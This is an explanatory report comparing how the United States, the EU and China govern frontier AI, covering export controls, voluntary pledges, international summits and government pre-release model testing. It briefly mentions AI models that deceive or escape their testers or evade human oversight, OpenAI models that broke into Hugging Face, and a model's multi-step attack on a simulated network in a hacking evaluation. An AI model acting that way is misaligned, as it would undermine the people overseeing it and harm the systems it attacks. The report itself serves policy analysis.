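On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. The additions are still a proposal, but MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), the official announcement, imposed a binding requirement, effective that day, that companies register before exporting any of these technologies. The controls do not cover technology that companies had already published or foreign customers' access to a model through an online interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US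 rivalry* (2026).

Part of the proposal addresses severe risks. It would ban exports of AI technology that writes and mutates malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that helps find software vulnerabilities. In ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesman linked the controls to keeping AI under human control and promised almost immediate licences for open-source releases. Export controls can keep dangerous tools from foreign buyers, but they do not require developers to test their models or secure their laboratories.

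Companies took some steps of their own. Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model in stages in August, after finding that it was nearly as good at hacking as American models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company admitted it would not be able to control how people modified the model once the weights were public. A staged release gives defenders time to fix software before attackers get the same tool, but only until the weights are released.

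In October ByteDance's research unit, Seed, announced an Alignment and Preparedness team and began recruiting ten researchers. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) reported in November that officials were planning further standards and legislation that would extend to how companies develop AI, though without a timetable.

### Does "voluntary" mean anything when the state is so powerful?

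The case for scepticism starts in April 2021, when Chinese internet companies signed pledges that no executive involved would have thought optional. Regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market power. Three days later they summoned 34 internet companies and gave them a month to find and correct their own violations. Within days the market regulator was publishing the companies' signed pledges to obey the law.

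AI developers depend on the state in more ways than most internet companies do. They need the CAC to clear each public chatbot. Many also receive local subsidies and vouchers for computing power, which Lawfare describes as part of a wider system of incentives. An official who wants a company to follow a guideline can therefore delay a filing or withhold a subsidy without mentioning the guideline. This would be a strong form of the indirect enforcement described earlier.

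In a state television interview carried in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, similarly said that the safety framework is not compulsory but that regulators can use it as a ruler to measure companies by. Officials also talk to companies well before they publish rules. Closed-door discussions about limiting foreign access to advanced models began in June 2026 and involved Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026). Officials could use these meetings to give orders, but the meetings also gave the companies a chance to object, and the resulting proposal was fairly favorable to open models.

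However, there are signs that some companies have not followed the voluntary texts, which suggests that informal power does not make every such text binding. ByteDance's cloud business promised in December 2024 to set up specialised safety teams. When ByteDance's Seed announced its own team 22 months later, a Chinese newspaper called it the first such department at any frontier AI laboratory in the country, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026). If that is right, the other signatories had not built one either. They may still have kept their promises, because most large Chinese technology companies already had security and content-moderation staff whom they could count as a safety team, and Seed was not the part of ByteDance that signed.

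Test results also suggest weak safeguards. CAICT, which had announced the commitments, later evaluated coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. The US government's evaluation of Zhipu's GLM-5.2, published by NIST, found that the model would help develop software exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. It resisted attempts to trick it better than other Chinese open models did, so Zhipu had evidently done some safety work. The American evaluators have an interest in making Chinese models look bad, but CAICT does not.

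These results show that state influence had not produced strong safeguards. None of them shows a clear breach of the 2024 commitments, because the commitments set no minimum level of safety. No Chinese regulator has announced a penalty against a company for failing to keep them.

Some companies have not complied even with the binding rules. In June 2025 the CAC said that the first stage of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 non-compliant products, including apps and agents. The campaign shows that the state can act against many companies when it chooses to, but also that many don't comply until it does.

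The most likely explanation is that officials save their pressure for what they care about most. They watch political content closely, and companies respond to that scrutiny. Loss of control has ranked lower. The same Concordia AI newsletter reports that a major state-affiliated think tank rated it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. That may be changing, given how much space the 2026 framework devotes to models that escape or deceive their testers.

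The October export controls suggest that informal requests were not always enough, since the commerce ministry imposed a public registration duty on companies it had already been consulting. DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered within six days, according to a state media account quoted in ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). That speed proves little about safety, because registering is much easier than building a safety team. The companies also had a strong reason to hurry, since they could not legally export the listed technology until they had registered.

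## How do the three approaches compare?

On frontier AI, the United States relies largely on promises, and the European Union has relied on law only since August 2025. China closely controls what chatbots tell the public but, much like the United States, has mostly left the most severe dangers to guidance and promises. The common summary, which contrasts American promises with European law and Chinese state control, is therefore misleading about China. Academic versions are similar. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025), for example, contrasts a market-flexible American approach with a rights-based European one and a state-centric Chinese one.

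### July 2023 and December 2026

The table compares the three approaches at the end of July 2023, ten days after the first White House commitments, and in early December 2026. It leaves out American state laws and general laws, such as privacy laws.

| Point | Year | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | 2023 | Weapons, hacking, self-copying, control of physical systems, bias | None for frontier models (AI Act still a bill) | Illegal content, deepfakes, rights of users and couriers |
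| | 2026 | Hacking, biological and chemical threats, alignment | Weapons, hacking, loss of control, manipulation, fundamental rights | Rules: mostly content<br>Guidance: weapons, hacking, loss of control |
| Who drafts | 2023 | White House, in talks with companies | Commission, Parliament and member states | Internet regulator and other agencies |
| | 2026 | White House and companies | Act: EU legislators<br>Code: independent experts | Rules: regulators<br>Guidance: standards committee<br>Pledge: industry alliance |
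| Who signs | 2023 | Seven companies | Nobody | Nobody |
| | 2026 | Accord: six companies<br>2023 text: sixteen | Code: 26 companies by August 2025, one for a single chapter | Pledge: seventeen companies |
| What companies disclose | 2023 | Public report on each significant new model | Nothing specific to frontier models | Filing and security assessment, to the regulator |
| | 2026 | 2023 text: the same public report<br>Accord: audit findings, to the company's directors | Notification and risk report, to the AI Office<br>Summary of training content, to the public | Rules: filing and security assessment, to the regulator<br>Pledge: abilities, limits and risks |
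| Who checks | 2023 | Nobody | Nobody | Internet regulator |
| | 2026 | Internal team, auditor and directors<br>Government testers, if the company agrees | AI Office and outside evaluators | Rules: internet regulator<br>Pledge: nobody |
| What follows a breach | 2023 | No set penalty | No penalty | Small fines, orders to stop updating a service |
| | 2026 | No set penalty | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or recall | Rules: fines, suspension<br>Pledge: no set penalty |

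In July 2023 the EU had fewer measures on frontier AI in place than the United States or China. It had no law on frontier models and no pledges from the companies that built them. General laws still applied to those companies, and Italy's data protection authority had blocked ChatGPT for most of April over privacy.

By December 2026 the EU had the most extensive rules of the three. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the safety chapter of the EU's code goes far beyond what the industry was doing when the code came out. The EU's rules also cover the broadest range of risks. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists threats to fundamental rights alongside hacking and loss of control. American officials have instead narrowed the risks they cover. The accord leaves out bias, and *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*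 (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the federal testing framework of August 2026 is for hacking abilities.

### Different kinds of act

The row on who signs is the weakest part of the comparison, because a signature means something different in each place. A company that signs the White House accord makes a promise to the president and the public. A company that signs the EU's code chooses how to meet duties it already has. The 17 Chinese companies signed a text from an industry alliance. The alliance has no power to punish them, though the government bodies that guided its founding can.

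Refusing to sign has different consequences in the EU and the United States. Meta rejected the EU's code but must still obey the AI Act, whereas Microsoft stayed out of the US accord and has no federal duty in its place. The accord at least provides for outside auditors, so having fewer signatories than the Chinese pledge (six against seventeen) does not by itself make it weaker.

The EU can also turn a developer's promise into an obligation. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can open a "structured dialogue" with a developer whose model poses a systemic risk. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. Neither the White House nor the Chinese alliance can do this with the commitments that companies signed.

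A company facing a fine in the EU also has legal protections. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 101*, the Commission must send the company preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the EU's top court can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A company that loses officials' goodwill in Washington or Beijing may suffer more than one that is fined, but it may have no decision to appeal.

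Comparing only two dates leaves out the fifteen months of Executive Order 14110, when the United States imposed a binding duty on frontier models and the EU did not. The table also covers only formal powers, not the staff available to enforce them. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began.

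### Releasing a record-breaking model

Suppose a developer is about to release a chatbot whose model is more capable than any before it. In the United States and the EU, the developer is an American company that has signed every voluntary commitment open to it. The leading American developers don't offer their chatbots in mainland China, so there the developer is a Chinese company that has done the same.

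In July 2023, no federal law required the American company to red-team the model or to tell any official that a launch was coming. The company had promised the White House that its own staff and outsiders would red-team the model, and that it would publish a report on the results. These promises applied because the model was more powerful than GPT-4.

In the EU, the company had made no commitments and had no AI-specific duties, so it could have launched in Paris without telling the Commission. Its main legal concern would have been data protection.

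The Chinese company had made no specific promises either, because the 2019 principles and 2021 norms had no signatories. But it had to label misleading synthetic media, carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the internet regulator, the CAC. In practice, it could not have launched that month. Baidu was still waiting for clearance, and the rules on generative AI were two weeks from taking effect.

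By December 2026, the American company has promised to monitor the model during training as well as after release. It has also promised to hire an auditor by 31 December, so it could launch on the 5th without one and not break that promise. It can choose whether to let the government examine the model first, and the June order gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Still, after the export controls on Anthropic's models, the company would be unwise to launch without warning officials.

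In the EU the company must contact officials long before the launch. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 52*, a developer has two weeks to notify the Commission once a model passes the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, or once the developer knows that it will. If training takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations spread evenly over 100 days, the model passes the threshold after

10²⁵ ÷ (5 × 10²⁶) = 0.02

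of the training, which is the end of the second day. The two weeks probably start even earlier. The act's preamble, in a passage that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, points out that developers allocate computing power in advance and so can know before training ends. The Commission must also keep a public list of these models, though it can leave out trade secrets.

Before the launch, the company sends the AI Office its risk report and publishes the summary of its training content. It does not need permission to launch, though the AI Office can intervene afterwards.

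The Chinese company has promised to red-team the model and to disclose its limits and risks. By law it must complete a security assessment, register the chatbot with the CAC and label its output. It must also register to export any AI technology on the commerce ministry's October list.

On the day before the launch, the EU's AI Office has a report on weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control. China's CAC has test results on 31 risks, the first of which is political subversion. The White House has any information the company chose to share.

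If tests in 2023 had found that the model gave real help to someone making a nerve agent, the American company could have launched it anyway without breaking its promises. In 2026, of the three, only the EU clearly requires the company to deal with such a finding before launch and gives an outside body the power to intervene if it doesn't. In China, instructions for making the agent would be illegal content if the chatbot gave them to a user, but the company does not have to report the finding in advance.

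The order changes if the company keeps the model for its own engineers. China's rules on generative AI don't apply, because the public can't use the model. The EU's authority is disputed, for the same reason as in the hacking incidents of 2026. The American accord has the least legal force of the three but covers the model most clearly, because it calls for monitoring during training.

### Why they differ

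Some of the difference comes from who can make binding rules. The CAC can write rules with other agencies, without a vote in the legislature. The European Commission can only propose a law, which the Parliament and the member states must then approve. An American president needs either a new law from Congress or an existing statute that can be interpreted to cover AI.

These procedures take very different amounts of time. The White House went from its first meeting with chief executives to signed commitments in under three months. China's rules on generative AI took four months from draft to enforcement. The AI Act took 52 months from the Commission's proposal to its first duties for general-purpose models. However, apart from those in American states, no other duties written for the most severe risks are now in force in the three jurisdictions.

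Most leading developers are American or Chinese, so much of the cost of the EU's law falls on foreign companies, which makes the law easier for European politicians to support. The dispute of November 2023 is good evidence for this, because France and Germany turned against statutory duties when they had developers of their own to protect.

Distance also makes the EU slower to learn what developers are doing. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company's blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The Commission now takes complaints from the public and from firms that build on the models, and has a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

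The three governments also have different aims. The EU wants one set of rules for its single market and puts a lot of weight on individual rights. Chinese leaders want to control information while catching up with American companies, so they regulate chatbots strictly and leave laboratories more freedom. The Trump administration wants the United States to stay ahead. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that, on the day of the accord, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

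In the United States, at least, the difficulty of getting a bill through Congress seems to have mattered more than what Biden or Trump wanted. Biden wanted a law and Trump has resisted one, yet both ended up with a White House pledge signed by much the same companies. The presidents' aims did make some difference, since Trump revoked Biden's executive order.

### Are they converging?

Scholars disagree about how similar the three approaches are. *Navigating AI Policy Landscapes* (2025) argues that they are similar because the United States, Europe and China (and Singapore) have adopted a risk-based approach or are moving towards one. Under this approach, governments sort uses of AI by how much harm they could do and set stricter requirements for the more dangerous ones. But this is weak evidence of similarity, because almost any sensible government would treat a surgical robot more strictly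 than a spam filter. Two governments could both do so and still disagree about whether a company needs permission to sell the robot.

Other researchers find both similarities and differences. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) describes work by Giardini and Fritz, who found that American and Chinese policies align on algorithmic discrimination and cybersecurity requirements, but that the United States tends to prohibit particular conduct while China licenses some systems. A company that needs a licence has to wait for it before launching, as Baidu did, whereas a company subject to a prohibition can launch and defend itself later.

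The scholars reviewed in *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) are less optimistic on the whole. Lim sees governments converging on safety and transparency but diverging in regulatory technique and in how they act internationally. Schmitt found a fragmented system centred loosely on the OECD, and warned that China, the EU and the United States compete to shape technical standards in their own interests. A statistical analysis of the topics in the three governments' AI policies also found differences in philosophy. However, that kind of analysis is based on word counts, and governments with very different philosophies can still require the same test.

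Technical standards show why both sides are partly right. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) describes how European standards bodies are writing detailed standards to go with the AI Act, and how China uses a complex set of national standards to turn its policies into specific requirements. In the EU, such a standard will eventually give developers of the most advanced models a stronger legal benefit than the code does. A company that follows it will be presumed to comply with the law, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of *Article 55*. China and the EU therefore use a similar tool, but meeting a Chinese standard that tests for political content does not help a company meet a European one on loss of control.

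Much of the disagreement disappears if one considers separately the risks governments name, the methods they ask companies to use and the legal force behind them. The three governments have moved closer on risks. In 2023 only the American text dealt with frontier dangers in any detail, but by 2026 all three had published or endorsed texts on hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that don't do what their developers intend. Their methods are also similar, since all three now expect companies to test and monitor their models.

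The three approaches have diverged in legal force. In July 2023, none of the three had a binding duty written for the most severe risks. As of December 2026, the EU has one, backed by fines, while the US federal government and China still rely on voluntary texts. EU officials are renewing their push for a global pact, hoping that the midterm elections have weakened Trump, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises.

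Companies could bring about some convergence without an international agreement. A developer that sells the same model in the United States and the EU has to do the EU's risk assessment, and it has little reason to make the model less safe for Americans. A Chinese developer that sells only in China doesn't have the incentive of EU sales to follow the EU's rules.

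## What did companies promise to groups of governments?

Most of what AI companies promised to groups of governments came from the White House commitments of July 2023. The G7 reused their wording in a code that October, and 16 companies accepted the main points in Seoul in May 2024. In Seoul, the companies also made a stricter promise to set risk limits in advance and hold back any model that exceeds them. Later summits in Paris and New Delhi added almost nothing on severe risk.

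### The G7 code

The G7's leaders issued their code of conduct on 30 October 2023 as part of the "Hiroshima AI Process", which they had started at their summit there in May. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists eleven actions. Eight of them closely match the eight White House commitments, from red-teaming to watermarks, and share some of the same details. Inflection AI, one of the seven original White House signatories, said in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that it was pleased the code would extend the July promises beyond the United States.

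The other three actions are new. Companies should publish their policies for managing risk, help write international technical standards, and protect personal data and intellectual property, including in their training data. The G7 also added nuclear weapons and threats to democratic values to the dangers companies should test for.

Under the G7 code, companies should not develop or release systems that pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". This goes further than the White House text, which did not require a company to withhold a model. But the G7 did not define "substantial", and no company had to sign. The code was also meant to be temporary, while governments worked on "more enduring and/or detailed" rules.

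### Reporting through the OECD

In March 2024 G7 ministers asked the OECD to find a way to monitor the code, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the American policy group CAIDP. The OECD tested a questionnaire with 20 organisations that summer and opened it to all eligible ones in February 2025.

By the end of November 2026, the OECD had published 60 reports from about 44 organisations, 25 of them in 2025 and 35 in 2026. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI reported in both years. Amazon and Google have also taken part, as have a Korean preparatory school and the Paris transport operator, but Meta and xAI have not. No Chinese company has taken part either, and Chinese companies are probably ineligible, because the scheme is open only to organisations in OECD countries and other countries that have joined the OECD's AI work.

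The first questionnaire had 39 questions on seven themes, including risk assessment, security, watermarks and research. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 of the resulting reports and found them hard to compare. They ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices and only one concentrated on specific models, so the reports were little help in finding out how a company had tested a particular chatbot.

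The reports did contain some useful information. According to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, which covers the first 20 reports, developers of highly capable models had set capability levels that trigger extra safeguards. Larger companies were trying out watermarks, but few organisations used them. Participants strongly objected to any ranking of the reports, partly because it might penalise honesty. This worry is fair, since a company that admits to a failed test could rank below one that doesn't mention its tests. But if nobody compares the reports, a company risks little by writing an uninformative one.

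The OECD launched a simpler version in May 2026, with tick-box answers that make comparison easier. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* draws on 31 reports submitted from June to September. Of the organisations that submitted them, 26 build or use AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), and 20 of those 26 have specific ways of identifying the risks. Only eight described assessments that also cover the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach. This gap is worrying given the summer's hacking incidents.

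All these figures come from organisations' own reports, which the OECD does not verify. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies respond to AI risks, criticises the new version for having no questions about which risks a company faces or which safeguard addresses which risk. A company could therefore describe its risk management at length without naming any risks.

OECD (2026) announced that more than 50 organisations had pledged by the launch to use the new version. By the end of November, fewer than half of them had appeared on the OECD's list of 2026 reports. Mistral was among those missing, but the OECD's next analysis will include reports that arrive by 15 January 2027.

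### Bletchley

Two days after the G7 published its code, Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), including the United States and China. China is not in the G7 and had no part in its code. New Zealand joined the declaration a year later.

In the declaration, governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and models that humans fail to control. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to develop their own policies, which could differ "based on national circumstances". That phrase probably made it easier for the United States and China to sign the same text, since neither had to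 change any law.

No company signed the declaration, which only encourages developers to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. Some companies agreed at the summit to let governments test their models. British officials had asked the leading developers to publish their safety policies before the summit, and several did. Anthropic had already published a more specific policy that September, which tied stronger safeguards to what its models could do. At the next summit, 16 companies committed to publishing policies of this kind.

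### The Seoul commitments

Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, at the start of the Seoul summit. Nine of the sixteen signatories had already signed the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Mistral from France, Zhipu from China, and xAI.

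One paragraph of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) restates all eight White House commitments as "current best practices". The seven Seoul signatories that had never signed the White House document thus accepted its main points, though in much less detail.

The new part was the safety framework, which each company promised to publish before the next summit, in France. Eight numbered promises set out what the framework should contain and how the company should apply it.

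| Promise | What the company must do | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| I | Assess risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training | Which tests to run and whether outsiders take part |
| II | Set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain them with examples, and monitor how close its models are | Where the thresholds lie |
| III | Explain how it will keep risks below the thresholds | Which safeguards to use |
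| IV | Have a process for models that reach a threshold, and in the extreme not develop or deploy a model | Whether its safeguards have reduced the risk enough |
| V | Keep investing in its ability to do all this | How much to spend |
| VI | Assign responsibilities and enough resources | Who is responsible and what counts as enough |
| VII | Publish how it is carrying out the promises, and share more detail with governments or other trusted bodies | What to withhold as dangerous or commercially sensitive |
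| VIII | Explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" | Whether to involve any |

The second and fourth promises matter most because a company that keeps both cannot release a model whose risk exceeds the company's own threshold unless safeguards bring the risk back below it.

The promise's effect therefore depends largely on where each company sets its thresholds. Suppose tests suggest that a chatbot raises an untrained person's chance of making a dangerous toxin from 1% to 3%. A company whose threshold is a doubling of the chance must add safeguards or hold the model back, while one whose threshold is a 10% chance can release the same model unchanged without breaking its promise.

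The text limits this freedom a little. Companies should take advice on their thresholds from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate. It should also be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. A company that promised only to avoid "unacceptable harm" would arguably fail that requirement, because nobody could test for such harm.

However, companies may change their approach later if they publish their reasons. A developer whose new model is about to cross a threshold could raise the threshold and explain why. Allowing changes is reasonable because early thresholds were partly guesswork, but a company under pressure to match a rival's release is poorly placed to judge its own reasons.

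The definition of frontier AI gives companies another way to avoid the commitments, which apply only to general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A company whose best model is a year behind OpenAI's could say that it has no frontier models and so nothing to assess. But a model that trails the leaders can still be dangerous, especially if the leaders have advanced quickly.

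Signing also required more work from some companies than from others. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each published a framework before the summit, Google only days earlier, so the main new promise added little work for them. A company such as Samsung or Zhipu had to write a new policy and find people who could run the tests.

Four more companies had joined by 7 February 2025, just before the deadline: Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI (MLex (2025)). That made 20 signatories, three of them Chinese. Alibaba and DeepSeek were not among them, though both had signed the Chinese industry alliance's weaker text in December 2024. Twelve of the 20 had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

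Governments could have dealt with the problem of companies choosing their own thresholds. Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* reports that on the second day in Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU said they would aim to develop shared thresholds before the French summit. The French summit produced none. The ministers' examples of severe risks were AI that helps with chemical or biological weapons and AI that can evade human oversight. China did not join their statement, although Zhipu had signed the companies' text the day before.

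### Paris

The summits' agenda began to widen in Seoul. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), agreed by the leaders of ten countries and the EU and published by the Australian government, put innovation and inclusivity alongside safety. France went further and dropped "safety" from the name of its AI Action Summit, which it co-chaired with India on 10 and 11 February 2025.

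About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. It dealt mainly with wider access to AI, jobs and energy use. The statement praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but it didn't repeat Bletchley's warning about catastrophic harm.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement. The American delegation gave no detailed explanation, but Vice President Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity instead of AI safety, and warned against excessive regulation. A British government spokesman said the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Some critics suspected Britain of following Washington, but the British government denied this.

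Companies made no new joint promise on severe risk at the Paris summit, where the safety frameworks they had promised in Seoul were due. Several, including Nvidia and IBM, joined a coalition on AI's environmental effects. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity" and wanted the next one to spend more time on security risks and the speed of AI progress.

### New Delhi

That did not happen when India hosted the next summit in February 2026. TIME (2026) reported that it was the largest so far, with hundreds of thousands of visitors over six days. By 21 February, 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed its declaration, which described "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" as the basis for trust and economic benefits. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that the declaration contained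 no concrete commitments, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capabilities.

This time the United States signed, as did China. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) suggests that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation even though it opposes formal global governance of AI. The declaration also committed its signatories to very little, which probably helped it attract three times as many countries as Bletchley.

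The companies' promises in New Delhi were also modest. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Cohere and several Indian developers made the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, according to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* describes one of the commitments, which is to work together to produce evidence for policymakers on how people use AI. The other is to improve the testing of models across languages and cultures.

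Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called these "safety commitments". That label is too strong, because neither commitment mentions a dangerous capability or a reason to withhold a model. Testing in more languages could still help with severe risks, because a model that refuses a request for weapons instructions in English may answer it in a language that its developer tested less.

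Severe risk had thus lost its central place on the summits' agenda in a little over two years. Singh et al. trace the change from existential risk at Bletchley to "secure and trusted AI" in New Delhi in *For People, Planet, and Progress*. Host governments had some reason to make this change, since most of the countries that joined after Bletchley have no frontier developers to supervise and may care more about whether AI works in their languages and reaches their schools and clinics. The companies' Seoul commitments remained in place, but no later summit made them stricter. Switzerland will host the next summit, the first since the hacking incidents of 2026.

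## How do governments test models they cannot legally demand?

Governments ask for access, and the leading American developers have mostly agreed to give it. Officials in Britain and the United States have tested dozens of models, some before release. No arrangement they have made public lets them block a release. But in June 2026 the US government used export controls to take two models off the market and asked OpenAI to hold back a third, so critics now doubt that a company can safely refuse a government request.

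### How a testing agreement works

Developers that have signed agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's testing office, give it new models before launch and let it continue testing them afterwards. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the May 2026 announcement of the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

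Testers want these versions because a refusal doesn't show whether a model can answer the question. An ordinary chatbot that declines a question about a pathogen may still be able to answer it, and a user could find a way around the refusal or a thief could remove it from a stolen copy. Testers can examine the ordinary version separately to see how hard its refusals are to get around.

Government staff run the tests, whereas the September 2026 accord relies on auditors that the companies hire. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities. That is useful when the questions are secret, as they might be for nuclear weapons.

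The testers report their findings to the company, which decides how to respond. NIST describes the purpose as "voluntary product improvements" and a better understanding of AI within government. Its announcement mentions no power to delay a release and no duty to publish results. If testers found a serious weakness the day before a launch, the company could apparently still go ahead, although it would have to explain that decision if the weakness caused harm.

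### Britain asks first

Government testing of AI models first got international backing at Bletchley Park on 2 November 2023. Ten countries, the EU and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, discussed testing the next generation of models before and after release. China had signed the previous day's declaration but was not part of this group.

Britain's prime minister chaired the session, which produced a chair's statement that nobody signed. In that statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), participants "recognised the importance" of working together on tests, and governments would "plan to" share results. The British government still presented this as a move away from leaving safety solely to the companies.

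The statement set no dates and did not define access. It also made each government responsible for ensuring that outsiders tested the models developed in its own country. Most leading developers were American, so Britain had little claim to see their models first.

In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading companies had not given the UK's AI Safety Institute access to their new models before release. Google DeepMind was a partial exception. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the outlet that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. But Anthropic gave the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch that June, and by the end of the year the British and American institutes had published results from joint tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

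The US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. They were memoranda of understanding, which *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes as not legally binding. According to *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (Nextgov/FCW, 2024), the institute would see "major new models" early and work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

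The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out two weaknesses in these memoranda. They did not provide for public transparency about the tests, and they did not include every frontier developer. The Trump administration kept the agreements but renegotiated them, and the addition of the three companies in May 2026 partly fixed the second weakness.

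### What testers learn

For example, Britain's institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, tested Claude Mythos Preview and published the results in April 2026. Anthropic had given the model only to selected partners because of its skill at hacking. The institute put it in a simulated company network that took 32 steps to attack from start to finish. It was the first model to complete all 32, doing so in three of its ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps per attempt.

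Ten attempts is a small sample, so if each attempt was independent, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The institute noted that nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result does not show that the model could break into a well-protected one.

Even so, the test was valuable because few outsiders could have run it. Anthropic had a commercial interest in claiming its model was extraordinarily powerful, and the institute could check part of that claim. By contrast, NIST needed no agreement to test Zhipu's GLM-5.2, since anyone can download that model.

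In June 2026 the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models and keep the results within government, according to *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026). Testing was to continue.

A review can also change a product without producing a public report. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company made "many changes" to GPT-5.6 after talks with the administration, and called the government's technical capabilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Altman had reason to flatter officials who would review the company's next model, but he probably did not invent the changes.

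### The order of 2 June 2026

Executive Order 14409 was meant to turn these separate arrangements into a common procedure. Trump had planned to sign it in May, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). Trump said he was worried about America's lead over China. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, and the final order cut this to 30 (NHPR, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026).

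The procedure begins with a classified test of hacking skill, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses to identify "covered frontier models". The order contains no threshold, so outsiders cannot work out which models are covered. Biology and loss of control are not part of the definition, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would presumably not be covered, though CAISI could still test it under a separate agreement.

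In the official text in the Federal Register, the 30-day period comes before the developer's planned release of the model "to other trusted partners". The Congressional Research Service reads it the same way, but Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, describes the period as coming before the model's public release.

Suppose a company plans to release a model to banks and power companies on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. Under the order, the government could have the model from 1 September, 30 days before the banks and power companies. If the 30 days were counted back from the public release instead, the government might not see the model until 2 October, when the banks already had it. The earlier access gives officials more time before the public launch and a chance to help choose which organisations get the model first.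 The order does not specify what happens if a company releases a model directly to the public.

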